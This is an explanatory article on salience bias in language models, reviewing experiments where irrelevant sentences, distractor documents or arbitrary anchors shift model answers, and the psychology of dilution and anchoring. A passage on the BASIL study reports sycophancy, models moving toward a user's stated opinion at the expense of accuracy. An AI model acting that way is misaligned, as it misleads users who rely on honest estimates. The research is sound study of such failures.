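# Salience bias in language models: giving details weight because they are in the prompt

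## What counts as giving a detail too much weight

Much of the text that a user or a program puts in a language model's prompt may have no bearing on the question. Salience bias is a model's tendency to give a detail more weight than its relevance warrants because the detail is present or prominent in the prompt. Psychologists studied a similar tendency in people, and debated whether it was a mistake, long before anyone tested for it in software.

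Suppose a user writes to a model: "My washing machine stops before the spin and leaves water in the drum. The filter is clean. How likely is it that the pump has failed?" The model answers 20%. Another user sends the same message with one extra sentence before the question, "I spent yesterday at a museum of steam pumps", and the model answers 35%. The museum visit can't have damaged the machine and isn't evidence about its condition, yet the estimate nearly doubled. The second user can't notice this because they never saw the first answer.

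### From prompt to probability

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) shows how added text changes these probabilities. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, gives "Europe" a high probability after "Greece is located on the continent of". Adding "Japan is in Asia" in front raises the probability of "Asia". This is an instance of what the paper calls contextual entrainment, in which a token becomes more probable because it has already appeared.

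A model's context is all the text it receives before it answers, including instructions, the user's words, earlier turns, stored memories and documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches documents that look related to the question and adds them to the context, so the model can use them as well as its training. Some of these documents are irrelevant, and they aren't labeled as such.

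An experimenter can measure the probability a model gives an answer from the token probabilities, from a percentage the model writes out (as with the washing machine), or from the share of repeated runs that end in that answer. These measures can disagree. Jhang (2026) points out in *Hearsay or Fact?* that written percentages cluster near the ends of the scale, and that a model that already answers 100% cannot go higher when another sentence is added to the prompt.

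### Relevance as a ratio of odds

A detail is irrelevant when it leaves the correct probability of the answer where it was:

P(answer | case, detail) = P(answer | case)

The bar means "given", and "case" stands for all the other information the model has about the problem. So a detail's relevance depends on both the question and the rest of the case. A family history of an inherited disease matters a lot before a genetic test but hardly at all after a conclusive result.

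To measure how far a model departs from this, it helps to turn probabilities into odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. An answer of 20% is odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. An answer of 35% is odds of 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

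The likelihood ratio is the probability of the detail if the pump has failed, divided by its probability if the pump is working. Dividing 0.54 by 0.25 gives about 2.15. The model has in effect treated museum visits as 2.15 times as common among people with failed pumps as among people with working ones, when the right ratio is 1.

Percentage points would make the same error look larger or smaller depending on the starting answer. An odds ratio of 2.15 moves an answer of 2% to about 4%, one of 50% to 68%, and one of 90% to 95%, which are changes of about 2, 18 and 5 points.

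Some researchers take the logarithm of the ratio, which the statistician I. J. Good called the weight of evidence. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) report it in decibans, ten times the base-10 logarithm, in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* In the example, the museum visit gets a weight of 3.3 decibans when it should get zero. Igoe and colleagues showed models a biological hypothesis and up to 16 related experimental results, asked for a probability as the results accumulated, and compared the size of each revision with what the true outcomes justified. Every model overreacted on average, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. The worst was the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B answering without written reasoning, whose revisions were about eight times too large. Most of the results had some bearing on the hypothesis, and overreaction alone doesn't show that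 prominence was the cause. But a model can also give a relevant detail too much weight, by treating weak evidence as strong. The correct weight is easiest to state for an irrelevant detail, because it is zero.

Whether a detail is irrelevant is easiest to judge in school arithmetic, where logic settles the matter. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) take a problem about the ages of Jessica and Claire, add a sentence about the age of Claire's father, and check that the answer is still 24. Outside arithmetic, the word "irrelevant" covers very different things. Neither "Messi is a football player" nor "Japan is in Asia" contains the information needed to place Greece on a continent, but Niu and colleagues note that the two could affect a model quite differently. They also found a sentence that should count as irrelevant but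 helped. Asked to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama 3.1 8B favoured words such as "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russian in Russia came first, "Spanish" moved to the top. The added sentence contains no fact about Argentina, but it clarifies what sort of answer the user wants. A fair test therefore needs a question that is clear without the added sentence.

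### Paired prompts

The basic test uses paired prompts, which are identical except that only one contains the detail being tested. For example, both prompts might ask how likely a pump is to fail, while one also mentions a trip to a museum. A single answer of 35% doesn't show whether the model gave the trip too much weight, since 35% might be a good estimate. Comparing the two answers solves this problem because the tester only needs to know that the trip doesn't change the chance of failure, not how often pumps fail.

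An irrelevant sentence should not change a model's estimate at all, but the right amount of change is harder to establish when the sentence is relevant, as Jhang's experiment shows. Jhang took up to 240 everyday scenes, each with a hypothesis about it, and added a sentence that human annotators had marked as either strengthening or weakening the hypothesis. The estimates before and after came from separate calls, so the earlier one was not in the context to influence the later one. In all 15 set-ups, which included GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the probability moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. The phrase introducing the sentence also affected its weight. In 13 set-ups, the probability moved 2 to 9 points further with "Here is something else you learned" than with "Someone said that". Jhang does not judge whether 16 points was too much or 29 too little, because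 the annotators had marked only the direction of the change and not its size.

Comparing pairs of prompts still requires care. Software usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and an experimenter has to show that the gap between the two prompts is larger than this random variation. The added sentence also makes the prompt longer, which might itself affect the answer. An experimenter can check this with a third prompt that mentions a museum of clocks instead. If clocks move the answer as much as pumps do, the word "pump" isn't the cause. An average across many cases can also hide the effect of a detail that pushes half the answers up and the other half down.

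### Sycophancy, false statements and position

Small changes to the washing-machine message produce effects that look like salience bias in a table of results but have other causes.

Suppose the extra sentence is "I'm fairly sure it's the pump". A model that moves to 35% may now be showing sycophancy, agreement with a user's stated view at the expense of accuracy. Or it may be reasoning sensibly, since the owner has heard the machine and the model hasn't. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates these explanations by comparing three versions of the prompt: one with no opinion, one that attributes the opinion to a named person, and one that attributes it to the user. For GPT-4o mini, the total shift in log odds was 0.398, and 0.323 of it appeared when the opinion was attributed to the named person. For Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model, the total was 1.161, and nearly all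 of it appeared only when the opinion was attributed to the user. Without the named-person version, both shifts would have looked like sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues concede that the control is imperfect, because quoting someone else's view may hint that the user shares it. The museum visit avoids this problem because it expresses no opinion for the model to agree with.

Now suppose the sentence is "An engineer found the pump motor burnt out", but no engineer ever came. A model that answers 95% has weighed the sentence properly, because the sentence would settle the matter if it were true. The answer is bad because the model accepted a false sentence. "Greece is in Asia" is the same kind of case, since it is false but bears directly on the question. Experiments that mix false statements with irrelevant ones measure credulity and salience bias together. The two need different remedies,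 because checking facts doesn't stop a model from giving weight to a detail that is true but irrelevant.

A position effect occurs when the weight of a relevant fact depends on where it appears in the prompt, as when moving "The filter is clean" from the start of the message to the end changes the answer. Igoe and colleagues tested for this by changing only the order of the sentences. One of the models they had trained gave the most accurate forecasts of its family and also showed the strongest preference for early evidence, about 1 deciban, or a factor of 1.26 in the odds. Having a model write out its reasoning first cut the preference by about half a deciban. Position and salience can also work together, since an idle remark may get more weight in the last line than in the middle. Separating the two effects requires pairs in which the detail appears in several places.

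### Why a mention might be a fair clue

There is a serious argument that a model that responds to the museum visit has made no mistake. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that conversation is cooperative, and that listeners expect speakers to follow certain maxims, including the maxim of relation, which is to be relevant. A repairer who heard about the steam pumps over the telephone would wonder why the caller mentioned them.

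The definition of irrelevance above concerns the visit itself, but the model's evidence is that a user chose to mention the visit. If people with failed pumps mention pump museums 2.15 times as often as other people do, then 35% is right. That seems far-fetched for steam pumps, but it may well be true of a symptom that a patient takes the trouble to report. Shi and colleagues remark that most test problems for language models, like exam problems, contain only information that the solution needs. A system that has seen thousands of such problems also has some reason to find a use for every number.

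Psychologists have already had this argument over the dilution effect, which Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley demonstrated in 1981. As Tetlock and Boettger describe in *Accountability* (1989), people who learned only that a student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week predicted grades far from the average. When they also learned how many plants the student kept, their predictions moved back towards the average. The irrelevant fact weakened the effect of the relevant evidence, whereas an arbitrary number in human anchoring experiments pulls the estimate towards itself. The mathematics in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) allows for the same possibility, since new text can shrink or widen the margin a model had already put between two answers. A paired prompt can detect dilution only if the case contains strong evidence to dilute.

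Tetlock and Boettger repeated the experiment with details that at least 80% of a separate group had judged worthless for predicting grades. When students saw only study hours, their predictions differed from the average of 3.0 by 0.575 grade points. Adding the worthless details reduced the difference to 0.315. Among students who expected to have to justify their predictions in an interview, it fell from 0.62 to 0.11. Their notes show that they put extra effort into finding a use for the worthless details. One decided that a student who had never dated anyone for more than two months must be emotionally unstable and therefore likely to do poorly academically. Tetlock and Boettger acknowledge that a good Bayesian might well expect details to matter if an experimenter chose to supply them, although they had told their students that the information might be of no use.

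Norbert Schwarz and colleagues tested the conversational explanation in *Base rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation*. German students relied more on an uninformative personal description if they thought it was a psychologist's statement than if they thought it was a random sample drawn by a computer. In *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, Igou and Bless (2005) warned some participants that some of the product information they would read might be irrelevant, and the dilution effect disappeared. Kemmelmeier (2007) reanalysed their data in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?* and found at best weak support for the conversational explanation.

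Later work doesn't settle the question either. Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, had witnesses in a murder case supply the irrelevant facts, so that the experimenter wasn't vouching for them. Evidence that the defendant had made threats raised the average estimate of guilt from 59% to 66%. When another witness added that the defendant took long strides and wore bright clothes, the estimate barely changed, from 63% to 61%. But that witness was also the unreliable one, which makes the result hard to interpret.

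*The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) describes a cleaner case, an early experiment by Shanteau with two boxes of beads. One box held 70% white beads and 30% red, and the other held the reverse. After two white draws, the correct probability that the beads come from the mostly white box is about 84%. Drawing one more white and one more red should not change that probability, because the two draws cancel exactly. But people's average estimate fell from 69.3% after the two whites to 64.0% after one cancelling pair and 60.6% after a second. No speaker had selected the beads to make a point, though being asked again may have suggested that the answer should change. Grice's maxim therefore probably explains only part of the human effect.

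Whether a model should treat a detail as a hint depends heavily on how the detail got into the context. Doing so is often sensible when a person typed the detail into a question. But if a program pasted in a whole patient record, nobody chose each line for its relevance to the question, so the maxim is no reason to treat each line as a hint.

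## Experiments that add irrelevant sentences to problems with one right answer

The simplest paired prompts are school arithmetic problems with and without an irrelevant sentence, which researchers call a distractor. Early experiments added one distractor to each problem, and later ones added thousands of words of unrelated text.

### One extra sentence

The problem about Jessica's age comes from GSM-IC, a test built from 100 problems in GSM8K, a public collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. Shi and colleagues added a sentence to each problem, using templates with blanks for a person and a number. Some sentences were on the problem's topic and others were not, such as one about somebody's shoe size. The person could be linked to a character in the problem ("Jeanne's neighbor") or be a stranger, and the number could be close in size to the problem's own numbers or more than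 ten times larger or smaller. They checked by hand that each sentence was acceptable English and left the solution unchanged. This produced 58,052 problems, and they tested models on 4,000 of them.

In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, and the model must work out what she will spend on soap in a year. She needs six bars, so the answer is $48. The irrelevant sentence is about Maria's neighbor, who buys new shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. When the prompt showed how to reason step by step, the model multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96. When the prompt instructed it to split the problem into smaller questions first, its solution had Maria buying soap every 10 months, and it answered $960. The $960 answer clearly uses the neighbor's number, whereas the $96 answer is wrong because it leaves out the fact that a bar lasts two months.

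The main model tested was code-davinci-002, released by OpenAI in 2022. With step-by-step prompting, it solved 95 of the 100 original problems and 72.4% of the versions with an irrelevant sentence added. For the related model text-davinci-003, accuracy fell from 80% to 68.4%. The sentence's topic had the largest effect, with code-davinci-002 scoring 63.1% when the sentence was on topic and 80.7% when it was off topic. Accuracy was about 8 points lower when the sentence mentioned a person linked to the story rather than a stranger, and about 4 points lower when it contained a number similar in size to those in the problem rather than a very different one. *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) repeated the test on Meta's open model Llama-2-70B-chat. Accuracy fell again, and it fell more with on-topic sentences.

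Part of the overall loss may come from how Shi and colleagues chose the problems. They kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, so some failures would probably have appeared after any change of wording. But the selection can't explain why on-topic sentences did so much more harm than off-topic ones, since both kinds were added to the same 100 problems. That comparison is the best evidence in the paper that the content of the added sentences matters.

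The paper also reports that no prompting method, when the model gave a single answer, solved more than 18% of the problems under every distractor. Step-by-step prompting solved 6%. That figure is low mostly because the measure is strict. Each problem appeared with about 40 different distractors on average, and a model that was right 72.4% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would almost never get all 40 right.

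### Clauses that look useful

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used distractors that are harder to dismiss as irrelevant than shoe sizes. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers. They then wrote a second version, GSM-NoOp, adding a statement that seems relevant to the calculation but doesn't affect it. ("No-op" is a programmer's word for an instruction that does nothing.) In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

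The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 65%, comes from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. It scored 83.7% on the full GSM8K test and 18.0% on GSM-NoOp, so the drop is in percentage points. A fairer baseline is the same templates without the extra statement. Against that baseline, Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7% to 18.0%, GPT-4o from 94.9% to 63.1%, and o1-mini from 94.5% to 66.0%. The best of the 25 models was o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, which fell from 92.7% to 77.4%.

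Other researchers disputed this paper's statistics, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that some of the smaller drops from changing only names and numbers are not significant under their critics' assumptions. GPT-4o's loss of 32 points over 5,000 problems is far too large to be insignificant under those assumptions.

### From a sentence to a full context window

Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025), in *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, tested 13 models on 56 GSM8K questions per experiment. In one condition, they added Wikipedia pages, financial statements and news articles after the question, filling up to 90% of the model's context window. GPT-4o answered 35 fewer questions correctly (a drop of 62.5%), and o1-preview answered two fewer (3.57%). The average drop across the ten models tested in this condition was about 56%.

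These losses are hard to attribute to salience bias. The models gave no answer about 30% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B never gave one. One model was asked how many apps Travis had on his tablet and began to recount the history of an American military medal. It had stopped working on the problem, which is a different failure from giving the medal too much weight in the sum. Models with larger context windows also received more text, so comparing the models by their percentages isn't fair. The study didn't test its three Claude models in this condition because of limits on Anthropic's service.

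A second condition in the same study is closer to GSM-IC. It added a few harmless details to the story. For instance, one problem about Claire, who makes a three-egg omelet every morning, also mentioned that she is a fitness enthusiast. GPT-4o's score did not drop, and o1-preview again answered two fewer questions correctly. But each model wrote its own extra details, and some were helpful, such as a reminder to consider Claire's daily consumption and the number of weeks. The fitness detail also contains no number that a model could wrongly subtract, unlike the detail about the small kiwis.

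### NoisyBench

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) extended the design well beyond arithmetic. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, draws on 11 existing datasets. Three require a model to answer from retrieved documents (SealQA, MultihopRAG and Musique). Three test reasoning through logic puzzles (BBEH-Mini), competition mathematics (AIME25) and graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond). Two, the retail and airline versions of TauBench, have the model act as a customer service agent with tools. One, BBQ, tests for social stereotypes. The last two contain questions about the model's self-awareness and its wish to survive, and the answer counted as right is the one the testers consider safe.

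Each of the 2,766 questions appears in four conditions. The first has no distractor. The second adds random documents, and the third adds random conversations between other users and a chatbot. The fourth adds a hard negative, which is a distractor that closely resembles relevant material but doesn't help to answer the question. Most of the distractors run to more than 12,000 tokens. Lee and colleagues report these averages:

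| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

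According to the abstract, the scores of state-of-the-art models drop by up to 80%. That figure comes from the bottom row of the table, for an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by training a small Llama model on the output of its much larger R1. No other model in the table lost more than 44% of its score.

The averages are also harmonic means, which low scores dominate. For 11 scores the formula is

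harmonic mean = 11 ÷ (1/score₁ + 1/score₂ + … + 1/score₁₁)

With hard negatives, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.8 on the retail tasks. The harmonic mean depends on the sum of the scores' reciprocals, and this score adds 1.25 to that sum, while the other ten together add only 0.49. Without the retail tasks, the model's harmonic mean would be about 20 instead of 6.3. The ordinary mean of the same 11 scores falls 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ordinary mean falls 29%, from 80.2 to 57.0, while the harmonic mean falls 38%. These losses are still large, but far smaller than 80%.

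The size of the drop varied widely between datasets. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG and from 74.8 to 25.2 on the retail tasks. On the competition mathematics, it fell only from 87.7 to 83.2, and gpt-oss-120b fell only from 93.0 to 90.0. DeepSeek-R1, however, fell from 76.0 to 41.4. Mathematics had the shortest distractors, which may partly explain the smaller drops there.

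Lee and colleagues took the hard negatives for the three retrieval datasets from the datasets themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the others. It was given each question and told to write a long document that would make the problem harder without changing the correct answer. It then checked its own work, and this filter removed 2.7% of the examples. The last column of the table therefore measures performance against text designed to confuse models, and is weak evidence of how often a user's own documents would confuse them. The text may not all have been irrelevant, because the paper describes the hard negatives for the science questions as "conflicting" in one place and as irrelevant in another. A document that conflicts with the facts of a question also tests how readily a model accepts what it reads.

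Random documents and chats are a better guide to ordinary use, but the paper's text overstates their effect. According to the text, random distractors cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the stereotype questions from 94.0 to 60.5. However, the results table lists 60.5 as the score with hard negatives. The score was 90.0 with random documents and 84.0 with random chats.

Length alone doesn't seem to explain the losses. When Lee and colleagues mixed several kinds of distractor and held the total length constant, the mixture lowered accuracy more than any single kind did. Accuracy also fell as the distractor became more similar to the question, which fits the gap between on-topic and off-topic sentences in GSM-IC. Tools such as search and a calculator raised scores on clean prompts but lowered them when distractors were present. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model acting in several steps carries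 an early mistake into the later ones. They also trained models to resist distractors, with some success.

### Models released in 2026

The most informative test of newer models uses distractors with no meaning. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of random made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks. They tested eight models, including gpt-5.5, gpt-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral-Large-3, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Each model answered each question 20 times without the gibberish and 20 times with it, with each of ten gibberish texts used twice.

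Average accuracy hardly moved. For gpt-5.5 the change was never more than 0.9 points on any benchmark, and for gpt-5.4 never more than 2.1. But the averages concealed changes in both directions. Zhang and colleagues calculated, for each question *i*,

Δᵢ = accuracy with the added text − accuracy without it

and then took the average of the absolute values |Δᵢ|, which they call instability. They also averaged the losses among the worst-affected tenth of questions. Both measures would come out above zero even if the text had no effect, because 20 tries give a slightly different score each time and the worst tenth will always include some bad luck. So they estimated how large the measures would be from chance alone, by resampling the answers given without gibberish, and subtracted that amount.

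After the correction, gpt-5.5 had an instability of 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. Its average accuracy rose by 0.3 points, but it lost 10 points on the worst tenth. The loss on the worst tenth was 26.2 points for gpt-5.4 and 53.2 for Mistral-Large-3 on GPQA, a set of science questions. The gibberish improved gemini-3.1-flash-lite's GPQA score by 8.5 points. There was almost no correlation between models in which questions were affected, so testers can't expect a list of one model's fragile questions to work for the next.

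Salience bias can't easily account for this, since a string of invented words contains no detail for a model to overrate. The result is more useful as a baseline for the earlier experiments. Adding any text before a question will change some answers. On hard benchmarks, the gains and losses roughly cancel. They could not cancel on GSM-IC, because code-davinci-002 already solved 95 of the 100 problems, so its score could fall much further than it could rise. Instability alone would therefore have looked like harm from the distractor. A version of GSM-IC with gibberish in place of the irrelevant sentences would separate the two effects. Without that test, the difference between on-topic and off-topic sentences is the part of the loss that instability explains least well.

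Zhang and colleagues also tested one model, gpt-5.4, with more natural additions, including random web pages and earlier questions and answers in the same conversation. The instability persisted and tended to grow with the length of the text. They tested no Claude models, and the low reasoning settings are not ones people would choose for difficult work.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

The evidence so far suggests that reasoning helps protect models from irrelevant details. o1-preview held up best on GSM-NoOp and against the long documents. Zhang and colleagues found that more reasoning effort partly reduced the instability on MMLU-Pro. Writing out the steps plausibly helps a model notice that small kiwis still count toward the total.

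Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found tasks where longer reasoning instead lowers accuracy. Their simplest problems say that you have, for example, an apple and an orange, and ask how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. They inserted one to five distractors between the statement and the question, either statements full of numbers and probabilities or snippets of Python code. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right on the version with numbers. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% on that version and to about 80% on the Python version. OpenAI's o3 was steadier on the version with numbers. On the Python version, its accuracy started lower but improved with longer reasoning.

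The written reasoning suggests how this happens. The models would begin with the distractors, consider the simple answer, and then go back to the distractors, trying to find a use for every piece of information. Students in the dilution experiments similarly worked hard to find meaning in worthless facts. Gema and colleagues also asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on study hours, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving the model a few examples of real students with their grades largely corrected the error.

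Gema and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning length in two ways. In one set-up, they changed the length directly by telling the model how much to think, with prompts from "don't think" to "ultrathink" and a token budget. In the other, they let the model answer each question five times and compared the shortest answers with the longest. The second comparison is harder to interpret because a model may write more when it is already confused, in which case the confusion causes both the length and the error.

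Claude Opus 4 declined under both methods, so for that model longer reasoning seems to have caused mistakes. DeepSeek R1 declined much more steeply, from 70% to 30% with five distractors, but only when it chose its own reasoning length. Lee and colleagues also let models choose their own length. Without distractors, longer answers were better on some of their datasets and worse on others, but with hard negatives they were worse on all of them. Reasoning may amplify a distraction, but the results would look the same if distracted models just took longer.

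On GSM-IC itself, however, Gema and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high no matter how long the models reasoned. The safest interpretation is that some reasoning helps when a problem needs several steps, but a lot of it can hurt when the problem is trivial and the surrounding text looks difficult. The comparison between o1-preview and GPT-4o doesn't contradict this, because the two models were trained differently and their scores can't show what would happen if o1-preview reasoned for twice as long.

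### Should a solver assume that every number counts?

A pupil or a model used to exam problems may well expect the five undersized kiwis to affect the answer. Gema and colleagues themselves say that using everything in the prompt may be desirable. If they are right, some of the answers counted as errors are reasonable responses to a badly written question.

The objection is convincing for some items. In one GSM-NoOp problem, a customer buys 10 loaves at $9 and 10 muffins at $3, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The official answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini both subtracted the donated items first and answered $39. The word "if" makes the donation a condition of the question, so a careful person might well subtract them too. Chatziveroglou and colleagues went further and introduced their irrelevant documents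 as "some context you may find useful", so a model that looked for something useful in them was following the prompt.

GSM-IC has nearly the opposite fault. *DIMSUM* (2025), a study of how the sentences in a problem relate to one another, left GSM-IC out of its tests because a sentence about a brother's shoe size connects to nothing else in the story and makes the text awkward or even incoherent. A solver has little reason to use the number in such a sentence, yet accuracy was still lower on problems with off-topic sentences like it. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) tries to avoid both faults by generating problems from graphs that record which quantity depends on which, so the graph determines what is relevant, rather than a reader's interpretation of the text.

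But this objection doesn't explain many of the mistakes. A convention about exercises can't justify answering $96 for Maria's soap, because that answer ignores the shampoo and gets the soap wrong. Another GSM-NoOp item asks what Liam should pay for school supplies at today's prices, and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291. Even a charitable reading of the question doesn't justify giving last year's total when it asks for this year's.

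A model with a settled assumption that every number counts should also give the same answer each time. But when Shi and colleagues drew 20 answers per problem from code-davinci-002, at least one was correct for 99.7% of the problems. The model could usually reach the intended reading, and often did, but not reliably. Solved examples should also have changed such an assumption. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed two models eight solved problems in which the extra statement played no part, then asked a ninth of the same kind. Llama3-8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. In another trial, they showed eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra statement. In most cases, this did not restore the lost accuracy either. This second result is weaker evidence than they take it to be, because a solver who has seen eight versions without the extra statement has some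 reason to think it was added to the ninth on purpose.

People make these mistakes too. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies from 1979 to 2002 in which irrelevant information made some children and even adults less accurate at solving problems. But they didn't test people on the GSM-IC problems, and the grade-school student Mirzadeh and colleagues use as a standard is hypothetical. Without human scores on the same items, we can't tell whether GPT-4o's 32-point drop is worse than a ten-year-old's would be. Testing people would also identify the ambiguous items, because good solvers would disagree about them.

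### Changes that a right-or-wrong score misses

Testing a model on the same problems with and without an added sentence can show that the sentence caused errors, but the size of the drop in accuracy is hard to generalize to other uses. It depends on who wrote the added sentences, how they chose the problems, and how accurate the model was on the original versions.

Accuracy is also a crude measure of a bias that acts on probabilities. Suppose a model always prints its most probable answer, and the only two candidates for the price of Maria's soap are $48, which is correct, and $96. If the sentence about the neighbor's shampoo lowers the probability of $48 from 51% to 49%, the model prints the wrong answer, although the odds have shifted by a factor of only 1.08. A drop from 90% to 60% shifts the odds by a factor of six, but the model still prints $48 and the experimenter records no effect.

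## Experiments on numbers that pull estimates towards them

Experiments that ask for a number can detect changes that an accuracy score misses, because an estimate can shift without going from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Psychologists use these experiments to study anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have just been shown. Researchers testing language models have adopted the psychologists' questions and their way of measuring the effect.

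### The wheel of fortune

In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974, a wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. The wheel's number, called the anchor, gave no information about the United Nations, so it should have had no effect. The usual explanation is that people start from the anchor and adjust too little.

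Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced a measure of this pull in 1995, the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median estimate with high anchor − median estimate with low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose one group sees the number 100 before estimating how many windows an office block has, and another group sees 500. If their median estimates are 220 and 400, the index is 180/400 = 0.45. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did, and a negative index means the estimates moved in the opposite direction. The United Nations experiment gives 20/55, or 0.36. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) uses a human baseline of about 0.49, and *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) puts the typical human range at 0.3 to 0.6.

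The index measures how far the anchors move estimates, not how wrong the estimates are. If the office block has 400 windows, the high-anchor group is exactly right, but the index is still 0.45. The index also compares the two anchors only with each other, so it misses any effect they share.

### Forecasts with useful hints

In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 62 questions from a forecasting game that Yasseri and Reher had used to study anchoring in people. They gave the models a background fact with each question, such as last Sunday's temperature in Ottawa, and then added either a low or a high number. Each model answered each prompt 30 times. GPT-4's average anchoring index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 in the human study.

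But most of the added numbers were real evidence. When the question was Tesla's share price the following Tuesday, the anchors were the lowest and highest prices of the previous Tuesday, $326.00 and $343.55. For the temperature in Ottawa, they were forecasts of 60°F by "Tom" and 76°F by "Sally", which the paper treats as expert opinion. Twelve questions used forecasts like these, and the models followed them almost completely. On the median question, the gap between GPT-4's average answers was about 92% of the gap between the two forecasts, and for GPT-4o it was about 95%. With factual anchors, GPT-4's answers usually moved less than half as far as the anchors did. The average of 0.45 therefore combines heavy reliance on forecasts with moderate reliance on facts. Neither is obviously a mistake, and someone who knows only last Sunday's weather has good reason to rely on a forecast.

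Eight questions are labelled "irrelevant", but this refers to the background fact, not the anchors. One asks how many upvotes a Reddit post will receive. The background fact is the forum's number of subscribers, and the anchors are the lowest and highest votes among the forum's last ten posts, which are excellent evidence. No part of the experiment shows how an arbitrary number would affect the estimates.

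### Roulette wheels and slot machines

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, stayed closer to the original. The prompts begin with a sentence such as "The spinner stopped at 65", ask whether the share of some group of countries in the United Nations is higher or lower than that, and then ask for an estimate. Instead of collecting answers, Valencia-Clavijo computed the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% and took the weighted average:

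expected estimate = 0 × p₀ + 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + … + 100 × p₁₀₀

This average can move even when the most probable answer stays the same. The test covered six open models, including GPT-2, Gemma-2B and the largest, Llama-2-7B. The totals exclude the original question about African countries, because the famous experiment might have been in the models' training data.

Higher anchors mostly produced higher estimates. With anchors of 10 and 65, the median shift across the six models was 7.17 percentage points, or 13% of the distance between the anchors. The 20-point shift in people in 1974 was 36% of that distance. Valencia-Clavijo warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison, since the human figure comes from one question and the models' figure from five others. The effect varied a lot between models, and Llama-2-7B sometimes gave lower estimates with the higher anchor. All six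 models are also small and old, so a weak effect in them is little evidence about the assistants people use.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, put a sentence that mentioned a slot machine and a number in front of 100 factual questions. As a control, they compared each prompt with a version in which a string of X's of the same length replaced the number, so any difference must come from the number and not from the extra sentence. The models chose among nine answers by letter, and the researchers shuffled the order of the options.

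All four models tested moved their answers towards the anchor. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct moved most. A low number shifted its expected answer down by 14% of the range of options, and a high one shifted it up by 20%. For the untuned Llama-3.1-8B, the shifts were only about 4% each way. Contextual entrainment can't fully explain this, because the models answered with a letter, not with the number they had just seen. The paper is mainly about the circuits inside the models that carry the effect.

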